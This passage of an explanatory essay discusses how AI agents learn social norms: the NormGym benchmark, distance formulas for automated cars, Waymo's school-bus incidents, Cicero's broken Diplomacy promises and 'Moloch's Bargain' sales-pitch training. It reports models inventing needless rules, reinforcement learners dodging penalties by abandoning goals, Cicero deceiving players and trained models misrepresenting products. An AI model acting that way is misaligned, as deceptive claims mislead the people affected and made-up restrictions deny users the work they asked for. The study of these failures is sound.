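The newcomer sees a driver move across twice without slowing down, and thinks there is a 50% chance the karts touched. The other drivers then sanction that driver. The newcomer believes the club sanctions 80% of breaches and 5% of innocent drivers. Under norm B, the chance of a sanction is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425.

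| Norm | Probability before | Chance of a sanction if this is the norm | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: second move | 20% | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 41% |
| B: contact | 50% | 0.425 | 0.2125 | 55% |
| C: slowing down | 30% | 0.05 | 0.0150 | 4% |

The products add up to 0.3875, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The sanction doubles the probability of A and nearly rules out C, but B is still the most likely because the newcomer thought it more plausible to begin with. To tell A from B, he needs to see a driver move across twice when there is clearly no contact.

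The 5% allowance for mistakes prevents a single mistaken sanction from permanently ruling out the true norm. Without it, the probability of C would fall to exactly zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

### NormGym: fifty hidden norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current AI models can learn unfamiliar norms from sanctions. A newcomer enters a small simulated café with several other agents and has to complete two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The café has a hidden norm. The newcomer can break it and still complete its goals, but any agent that breaks it gets a red "X" that everyone can see for one step.

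The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot simply recall them from its training data. There are 50, in four families:

- **Access (12 norms):** where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave through the bottom door.
- **Procedure (11 norms):** how or when they may act. For example, nobody may move on two consecutive turns.
- **Coordination (16 norms):** how to queue. For example, the line must zigzag away from the counter.
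- **Allocation (11 norms):** who may use what. For example, agents in orange shirts must leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right door.

The newcomer interacts with the community for 200 steps. At each step it receives a picture and a written description of the scene, chooses to move or wait, and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. Simple planning programs control the other agents. All but one of these agents know the norm, and the remaining one ignores it so that the newcomer can see violations and their consequences.

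The model then keeps its final belief for six tests, three in the café and three in a different setting, such as a bank or library. An agent that takes the shortest route always breaks the norm in these tests. The main measure is joint success, the share of tests in which the newcomer completes both goals without any violations.

In NormGym, an agent earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation. One violation cancels the reward for both goals, so an agent never gains by breaking the norm. NormGym therefore tests whether an agent can work out the norm, but not whether it would follow the norm when breaking it would earn more points.

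The team tested seven language models that also accept images, and agents trained separately on each norm by ordinary reinforcement learning for a million steps. The table shows joint success, and the first five columns of results are for the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 48% | 67% | 30% | 55% | 51% |
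| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 45% | 21% | 48% | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 0% | 38% | 15% | 24% | 17% |
| Best reinforcement learner | 44% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 85% | 92% | 85% | 91% | 89% |
| Best human participants | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

The four smaller models all scored below 5%. Developers have since released stronger models than any of those tested. The human figure is also generous, because the team counted only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each one. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve the tests, but not how well a typical person would do.

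GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the team told it the norm, so it had more trouble inferring the norm than following it. The reinforcement learners had a different problem. One version completed every goal when the team removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only 11% of goals in the café with the penalties in place. It seems to have learned to avoid penalties by not pursuing its goals, much as an early version of GT Sophy pulled off the road to avoid collisions.

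### What the models missed

The stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 steps but little after that, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching agents comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

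In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a distance of six of someone from another group. It held this belief for more than 50 steps and revised it only when it was sanctioned itself. During those steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. NormGym sanctions every violation, so one unpunished move should have refuted the belief. Even if the community had punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 going unpunished would be about one in 80 million.

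The test's design may have contributed to this. Li and colleagues gave each model a memory of its last ten steps and a record of violations it had observed, with up to five earlier steps that had led to a sanction. Steps without a sanction dropped out of this memory after ten steps, so a model could easily lose the evidence from other agents' permitted moves unless its written belief already reflected it.

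The models also invented rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the true norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one test it worked out the correct shape of a queue but added an unnecessary exit route and areas to keep clear. An agent can often obey an extra rule and still succeed, so joint success only partly reflects this overcaution, but in a race an agent that obeyed invented restrictions would lose places.

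The team also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying what others did. They took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms. On one of the other two, it treated the agents' habitual pauses as evidence of a queueing rule.

Training a small model on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17 raised joint success from zero to at most 14%, or seven of 51 tests. The best result came from training the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether others' actions were allowed, but even then it learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

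*Reading the Room* (2026) uses a similar approach with text. Language models have to infer 48 invented norms, such as writing more than 400 words, from a community's debates. The sanctions in these debates are less clear than a red "X" and closer to how people usually express disapproval.

### Is a sanction a number or a message?

In most of these experiments, a sanction takes points away from the offender. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object to explaining norms this way. They cite the berry experiments, which several of them had worked on, as examples of the approach they now reject.

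They argue that people usually choose actions by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, rather than by adding up rewards. They complete the pattern from experience, much as a language model continues a text. On this view, a frown or a piece of gossip matters because it changes what everyone who learns of it considers appropriate. A sanction therefore informs the whole community about its norms, as well as penalizing the offender.

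Leibo and colleagues also point out that the results of reward-based models can depend heavily on numbers that the researchers choose. In the berry experiment, for example, agents earned 15 points for punishing an offender. If they had lost 5 points instead, they would have had no direct incentive to enforce the rule.

Research on people gives the objection some support. *Punish and Voice* (2013) found that punishment increases cooperation more when it also signals the norm. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examined whether people who watch others punish certain violations can infer a general rule of enforcement and apply it to new violations. These observers aren't punished themselves, so a theory that treats sanctions only as penalties would miss anything they learn.

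Learning agents can treat a sanction both as a penalty and as information about what the community forbids. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier learns from punishments that other agents receive, and the newcomer in the karting example learned from a sanction that carried no penalty. Köster and colleagues suggest that their punishing beam could represent a message, such as a raised eyebrow that makes someone feel ashamed. An agent trained to win also needs a reason to act on what it has learned. If its reward depends only on its finishing place, it will make a move it has learned is forbidden whenever it expects to finish higher by doing so.

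Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but argue that their theory explains the same facts more simply. Its simplicity is debatable, because the theory assumes a mind that has already absorbed much of human culture, including its norms. NormGym also casts doubt on using today's language models as a guide to how people learn norms. Sanctions may be messages to everyone, but the models were poor at interpreting those directed at someone else. This failure is not decisive, because the theory concerns people who already know their culture well, while the norms in NormGym are arbitrary and new.

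An agent that treats a sanction only as a penalty to weigh against winning will break the rule once winning is worth more, as in a professional foul. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) identifies a further problem, "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms much as it might exploit a loophole in its reward. For example, it could create an exception so that the norm no longer applies. Treating sanctions as messages might help if the agent learned the rule's purpose from them, but it can learn very little about purpose from a red "X".

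### Competition and unequal punishment

None of these experiments is a contest in which one agent wins by beating the others. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, members only decide whether to stay in the group. Köster and colleagues supplied enough berries that agents didn't need to compete for them. The agents in NormGym sometimes try to use the same seat or doorway, but they have separate goals.

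The other two studies use mixed-motive settings. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents share apples and a river that someone has to clean. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents want different berries planted, compete for those within reach and can benefit from others' work. One of these agents may fire its beam at another simply to get to a berry first, and the public record counts this as disapproval. The researchers suspect that in early training the classifiers learned to predict punishment wherever two agents were competing for food. Racing agents that learned from rivals' complaints would have a similar problem, since a driver has an interest in complaining about a fair pass.

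When a powerful member goes unpunished, what a learner should infer about the norms depends on how often he expects that member to be sanctioned. Suppose that the driver in the karting example is the club champion, and that nobody objects when he moves across twice. If the newcomer still expects the club to sanction 80% of breaches, he will lower his probability for norm A from 20% to about 7%. If he knows that the club sanctions only 10% of the champion's breaches, he will lower it only to about 19%, because he would expect nobody to object even if norm A were in force.

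A classifier that counts every unpunished act as approved cannot allow for powerful members escaping punishment unless it can identify them. Vinitsky and colleagues gave punished and unpunished cases equal total weight in training, so their classifier in effect predicts punishment for any act that is punished more often than average. Suppose that agents punish others on 5% of all occasions, and that they punish a certain offence 20% of the time when ordinary members commit it but never when powerful members do. If powerful members commit 80% of these offences, the overall rate is 4%, which is below average, so the classifier treats the offence as acceptable for everyone. If the classifier can identify powerful members, it will learn that only ordinary members should be punished, and the extra reward will encourage the agent to enforce this double standard.

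Some of NormGym's norms also treat agents differently based on shirt colour, and a newcomer scores well by following them. This is reasonable in a test of learning, but the same skill would let an agent learn a discriminatory custom just as accurately. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method might, in some games, select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. More examples of the same sanctions would not correct an agent that had learned such a norm, because it would already be predicting the community's behaviour accurately.

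## Automated cars among human drivers and pedestrians

Sony AI, which built GT Sophy, argued in 2022 that mobile robots will have to respect "soft" rules, much as racing drivers do, when they start to share spaces with people. Automated cars already face this problem on public roads. Driving is a mixed-motive setting because drivers compete for gaps in traffic and for the first move at a junction, but they all lose from a crash. Unlike racing drivers, the people around an automated car have not agreed to a contest, and many of them are on foot.

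Too much caution also causes trouble on the road. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, point out that an overcautious car holds up traffic, lets aggressive drivers take advantage of it and surprises the drivers behind it. They cite an analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California, which found that a human driver had rear-ended the automated car in 57% of them. Engineers therefore can't make a car considerate just by having it give way to everyone.

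### A formula for reasonable care

The law of negligence requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others, and courts work out what that means case by case. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned this duty into a mathematical model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), for Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. The car may still be in accidents that others cause, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it.

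RSS starts with the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

minimum distance = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car in front. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

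Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The follower takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s². Assume the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 21 metres per second, and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

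The result depends heavily on what the follower assumes:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
| The car in front brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 21 m |
| The car in front could stop instantly | 54 m |
| The follower takes a full second to respond | 44 m |

A car that allowed for the worst case would need almost twice the original gap, and other drivers would probably keep moving into it. The formula is exact, but someone still has to judge which numbers are reasonable to put in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose them, because the numbers determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

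Given the numbers, a follower that starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe will provably stop before hitting the car in front, unless that car brakes harder than B or reverses. The same argument applies each time the follower sets off. The proof also extends to sideways movements and shows that if every car follows the rules, no cars collide.

RSS also defines who is at fault. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines who must respond. A car that closes up on another must brake, and one that swerves towards another's lane must stop moving across. Even a blameless car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, which partly protects against the kind of loophole GT Sophy found in its own fault rules.

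### Right of way is given, not taken

In RSS, right of way is "given, not taken", so a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction or a pedestrian who steps out against a red light, if it has enough room to stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting him. The car may drive at normal speed past a person waiting on the pavement.

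Responsibility for a collision with a pedestrian also depends on the numbers used. For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a half-second delay and changes of speed of up to 2 m/s², which gives a protected distance of 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, they put the distance at roughly 15 metres, but the same assumptions actually give about 5. If a car crosses the runner's path 10 metres ahead and the runner fails to stop and hits it, the car is responsible under the 15-metre figure, but the runner is responsible under the 5-metre one.

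*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. In its account, the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. A safe distance can still be inconsiderate. For example, a car that creeps to just over half a metre from an elderly pedestrian could satisfy RSS and still frighten her.

### Weighing other people's interests

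Schwarting and colleagues approached consideration through social value orientation (SVO), a psychological measure of how much a person cares about someone else's outcome relative to their own. They represent it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming driver who slows down to let it through loses 2 points of reward, and the turning car gains 5. If the driver doesn't slow down, neither reward changes.

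| Type of driver | Angle φ | Utility of yielding | Yields? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −4.9 | No |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2 | No |
| Prosocial | 45° | +2.1 | Yes |
| Altruistic | 90° | +5 | Yes |

In this example, the driver yields if his angle is above about 22°. An automated car can't measure his angle directly, so it calculates the path he would take at different angles and picks the angle whose path is closest to the one he is following. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium to plan its own path and predict his at the same time.

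The researchers learned the reward functions from recorded human driving and tested the predictions on 92 merges onto a congested American highway. The baseline prediction was that other drivers would keep to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as purely selfish players reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it by 18%, and using an angle that the program kept updating reduced it by 25%, or about 13% in the typical error in metres. Merging drivers were significantly more competitive than drivers already in the lane.

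In one merge, a driver in the main lane appeared selfish at first, then more prosocial within about three seconds as he dropped back to let another car in, then selfish again once he closed the gap. His concern for others probably didn't change that fast. The angle may have reflected a tactical decision, such as backing off from a car that was coming across anyway. It would still help predict his driving, but it would be weak evidence that he was being considerate.

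The angle can also govern the automated car's own behaviour. In simulation, the car waited for two egoistic drivers to pass, then turned in the gap that an altruistic third driver left for it. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the same formula to yielding to pedestrians, and limits the angle to between 0° and 90° so that the car never gains from their losses. According to *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), neither pure selfishness nor pure altruism is best for traffic as a whole. A purely altruistic car gives its own progress no weight, so it might never take its turn.

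Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the angle could be a user setting. A passenger in a hurry could then make the car less considerate to everyone outside it. Passengers may choose a more generous setting, however. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which participants would accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. But they faced no real risk when they answered, and a passenger who is late for work may be less generous.

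The formula also requires engineers to separate a driver's own rewards from the other person's. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that this is difficult when both parties benefit, as they do from avoiding a crash. If each side counts the full benefit, even a completely selfish driver has a strong reason to brake, and an observer could mistake the braking for kindness.

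### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to the UK Government's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this phrase as an existing legal benchmark for human drivers. The phrase leaves many cases open, much as "reasonable care" does.

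The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposed ten principles. Under these, automated cars should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules. They should also behave predictably, respond to hazards, and interact safely with emergency services and with vulnerable people such as children and cyclists. The principles were still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Ministers have said they will consult further on the detailed rules and aim to have secondary legislation by the second half of 2027 (UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*).

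The government considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures are available only after the car is on the road. The draft instead describes behaviour that an assessor can test beforehand. Officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use with human candidates. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard for automated lane-keeping, based on a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

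Examiners can judge whether a car was considerate at a particular junction without a formula, though they may disagree, as football referees do. In workshops commissioned by the government, members of the public could readily describe how a careful and competent driver behaves, but they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. Critics say the standard is too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government replies that it is already higher than the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes distracted or impaired. One respondent to an earlier consultation said that if automated cars drive too cautiously, human drivers may become more aggressive around them.

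### Robotaxis learn to be assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, deliberately made its cars less timid in 2025. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that they had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Human drivers often do this, although it is technically against the rules.

Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic and Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco with them. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) also describes a regular passenger who now found the cars agile enough to take downtown, and a pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

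Waymo defends the change by arguing that people expect others to drive assertively. In Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, a company representative says the team had imagined a trade-off between assertiveness and safety but found that an assertive car is more predictable and blends in better. This is plausible for other drivers, who may not expect a car to hesitate when it has right of way, but less convincing for the startled pedestrian, who had expected the Waymo to wait.

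The company's crash record is very good. Bindley writes that its cars had covered 100 million miles without a driver, and that it reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers have. The UK Government cites reductions of 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% in crashes that injured cyclists over an earlier 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers.

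These figures can't show whether the more assertive driving is as safe as the earlier driving. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator. More than half of those miles therefore date from January 2025 or earlier, before the reports of rolling starts, so an overall crash rate combines the old behaviour with the new. It also leaves out conduct that frightens or endangers people without hurting anyone, and many breaches of a soft rule would be of this kind.

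### Passing school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo with no safety operator aboard drove past a bus's extended stop arm. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week at the time, and the regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

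The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 of them and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so and whether it had a software fix.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The description of the defect also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. If those features contributed, a rule meant to benefit some road users made the cars behave less considerately toward others.

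Waymo finished updating the software by 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). But its cars were involved in further incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, including one with a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining these incidents.

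On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it knew about had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had reported six incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

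Counts of incidents and citations are imperfect measures of how often Waymos illegally pass stopped school buses. Once a problem is in the news, schools look for it more carefully, so reports can rise even if the cars improve. A car can also pass a bus illegally without anybody issuing a citation. It would be better to compare the share of stopped buses that Waymos pass illegally with the share for human drivers, who also break this rule. Even if the cars did better than people, the repeated incidents would still matter, because thousands of cars run the same software and can repeat the same mistake.

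### Copy the drivers or obey the law?

Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as driving that others can predict, and conclude that the car must behave as much like a human driver as possible. A car that stops where nobody else stops may be obeying the law and still get hit from behind. On this view, roads have what D'Agostino called an ethos, and a driver who follows only the written rules misses part of what other road users rely on.

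Following the law to the letter isn't always possible, either. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck stopped in the lane. A driver behind it should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. Human drivers go around the truck, and Bindley reports that Waymos now do too.

Copying human drivers also copies their bad habits, such as speeding, rolling through stop signs and cutting in. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops only when it is safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. Waymo designs its cars to come to a full stop. Under the British draft, the drivers developers use for data and comparisons should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and "follow traffic rules". But if most drivers on a road slightly exceed the limit, those who obey it are not typical, and a car that imitates them may be less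 predictable. Under the draft, cars should drive both lawfully and predictably, but it doesn't rank the two.

Engineers can avoid part of this dispute by separating how a car predicts other drivers' behavior from how it chooses its own. A car needs to know that the driver behind expects it to roll through the stop sign, so that it can brake earlier and more gently and still stop. Schwarting and colleagues' method estimates how competitive or cooperative other drivers are in one step and sets the car's own level in another, so the car doesn't have to be as competitive as the people around it. However, its reward function still comes from human driving, so it may inherit some human drivers' habits.

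For the remaining conflicts, it matters who bears the risk. Going around a delivery truck when the opposite lane is clearly empty saves everyone time and endangers almost nobody. Rolling towards a pedestrian who hasn't finished crossing saves the passenger about a second but puts the pedestrian at risk. Passing a school bus endangers the children the rule protects. Following the law seems the better default, with exceptions that a company states openly and a regulator can reject. That would be slower than letting the company decide, and the cars would sometimes annoy people, but pedestrians would know what to expect.

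Robots that walk or roll along pavements have far fewer laws to follow than cars. Pavements have no lanes, and people settle who goes first with a glance or a small change of direction. Sony AI compares these adjustments to racing etiquette and expects robots to need them too. A fixed safety distance would be a poor substitute for them. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets someone standing in the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide, and must stay outside the circle of 50-centimetre radius that RSS draws around a standing pedestrian. Only 50 centimetres remain on each side, so the robot can't pass. A person would say "excuse me" and squeeze by. A robot could do the same if it slowed down enough to make a bump harmless, but people differ in how close they want a machine to come. Robots therefore have more reason than cars to copy human habits, and because they are slow and light, copying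 a bad one usually does less harm.

### Consent, stakes and stewards

People can take advantage of a car that they know will always give way, as a racing opponent could have done with the timid GT Sophy. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* analyses this as a weighing of benefits and drawbacks, in which a pedestrian in a hurry may gain by stepping out in front of a car that is sure to avoid conflict. The study had participants deliver pizza in virtual-reality city traffic to test whether other people's presence or the threat of a sanction would hold them back.

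Automated cars can train in simulation alongside simulated drivers, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator accurate for one way of driving may not be accurate for another. A new version of the software might do something odd that confuses real drivers but gets no reaction from the simulated ones. GT Sophy had a similar problem when its training opponents braked later than people do.

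Racing drivers accept that a rival may squeeze them towards the wall, and they can retire if they object. Stewards can call a collision a racing incident because the drivers accepted some risk of contact. That reasoning doesn't extend to pedestrians, such as a child on the way to school, who can't withdraw from traffic in the same way. Public bodies have to decide for them whether to consent to driverless services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger, accessibility and dealings with emergency services among its criteria for consent.

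The stakes also limit how engineers can learn from collisions. When Sony AI's agents rammed their opponents, engineers could change the penalties and train them again without anyone getting hurt. Engineers can't use the same trial and error on public roads, where collisions can injure people. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Deaths are also too rare to serve as a training signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers are involved in about one fatal accident per million hours, and that a car would have to drive 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate a thousand times lower. At two million miles a week, that would take almost 290 years, and they think the count should restart whenever the planning software changes.

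Roads also have no stewards who review each incident as it happens. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but state law at the time did not allow them to ticket a car without a driver. In Austin, a school district had to document the offences itself. More than a year passed between NHTSA's first investigation of the school bus incidents and its review of the fix.

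Britain's act provides for something closer to stewarding, with a regulator that monitors cars in use, independent investigators and powers to impose sanctions. Such a regulator could ask companies for recordings of close encounters, including those that caused no injury, and have trained people judge a sample of them. One advantage over racing stewards is that a ruling on one car could lead to a correction in every car that runs the same software. The regulator would also have to check that the correction worked, because the incidents in Austin suggest that it may not.

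## Language-model agents that negotiate and sell against rivals

A language model that runs a shop can usually name the rule it is about to break, because it has learned from text that includes competition law, consumer advice and many stories about swindlers. In contrast, a robotaxi that sets off past a stopped school bus has probably misread the situation, and the newcomers in NormGym had to work out an arbitrary norm from sanctions. It is harder to know whether the language model will follow the rules when breaking them is profitable.

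### Cicero's promises

Meta's Cicero (2022), an early test, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, and experienced players expect some betrayal. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

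A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. The designers trained the language model so that Cicero's messages to other players would match its plans at the time. But Cicero replanned as the talks went on, and it was not required to keep to a plan it had already described to another player. It could therefore make a promise that matched its current plan and break it by the end of the turn.

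Meta's researchers called Cicero "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024). In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend England there. A change of plan does not explain this well, because Cicero made the deal with Germany before it made the promise to England.

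### Training on whatever wins

Cicero's designers tried to build in honesty, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied training that rewards only success with an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each message, they gave the model a real text, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and instructed it to stay true to that text.

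For each text, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different short biographies, read both and chose one. In the first training method, El and Zou kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and trained the model to produce more like it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought. It maximises

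log P(winning message | source) + Σᵢ log P(thoughtsᵢ | source, both messages)

where the sum covers the 20 audience members.

The instruction to be truthful stayed in the prompt, but neither part of this formula depends on whether the model obeyed it. The audience couldn't enforce the instruction either, because it saw only the two messages and not the original text. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", and a simulated customer had no way to know that the product description did not mention silicone.

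A small calculation shows how selection alone can spread such inventions. Let p be the share of messages that contain one, and w the chance that a message with an invention beats a message without. The share among the winners is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

If 2% of messages contain an invention and these messages win 60% of the time, one round of selection raises their share, p′, to about 2.4%, an increase of a fifth. This happens even though nobody wanted inventions and most customers barely noticed them.

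### What rose, and by how much

The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other rows give the share of messages that a checking model flagged, before and after training.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales: gain** | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
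| **Elections: gain** | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Adds numbers not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Uses populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media: gain** | +7.5 | +2.4 |
| Adds numbers not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten flagged shares went up. The study's headline figures are relative increases, which look much larger than the changes in percentage points. For example, the relative increase is 188.6% for Qwen's added numbers on social media and 14.0% for Llama's misrepresentation.

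The first of these is a substantial change, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Selection alone cannot explain it, since choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share that contain an invention. Training must also have changed the model in some other way, perhaps by teaching it a punchier style with more figures. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped separate these effects, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and each other.

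The 14.0% rise is much weaker evidence. El and Zou ran the checking model three times, and in two runs it flagged 26 of Llama's pitches before training and 26 after. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

GPT-4o's checks differ in how closely they track falsehood. The misrepresentation check tests whether a pitch involves conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. The disinformation check only looks for numbers or quantitative claims that are missing from the source. It flagged a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss a false accusation with no number in it. Populist phrases such as "take back" need not be false. Human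 annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for most of the checks, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average. Added numbers in election statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

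### Was deception the price of success?

El and Zou call their result a bargain because the models' success came with worse conduct. They also found that this success carried over to people. When 38 people chose between sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's pitch 56% of the time, about as often as the simulated customers had.

But the trained model misrepresented the product in fewer than 3% of its pitches, so deception can't account for much of a six-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for the check to catch. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but sold barely any better. An engineer might therefore be able to discard the deceptive messages before training and keep most of the gain. El and Zou suggest using their checks in training, but warn that no set of checks will catch every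 kind of misconduct. The models could learn whatever misconduct the checks missed, just as GT Sophy learned behavior that its engineers' rules about fault missed.

### A year with a vending machine

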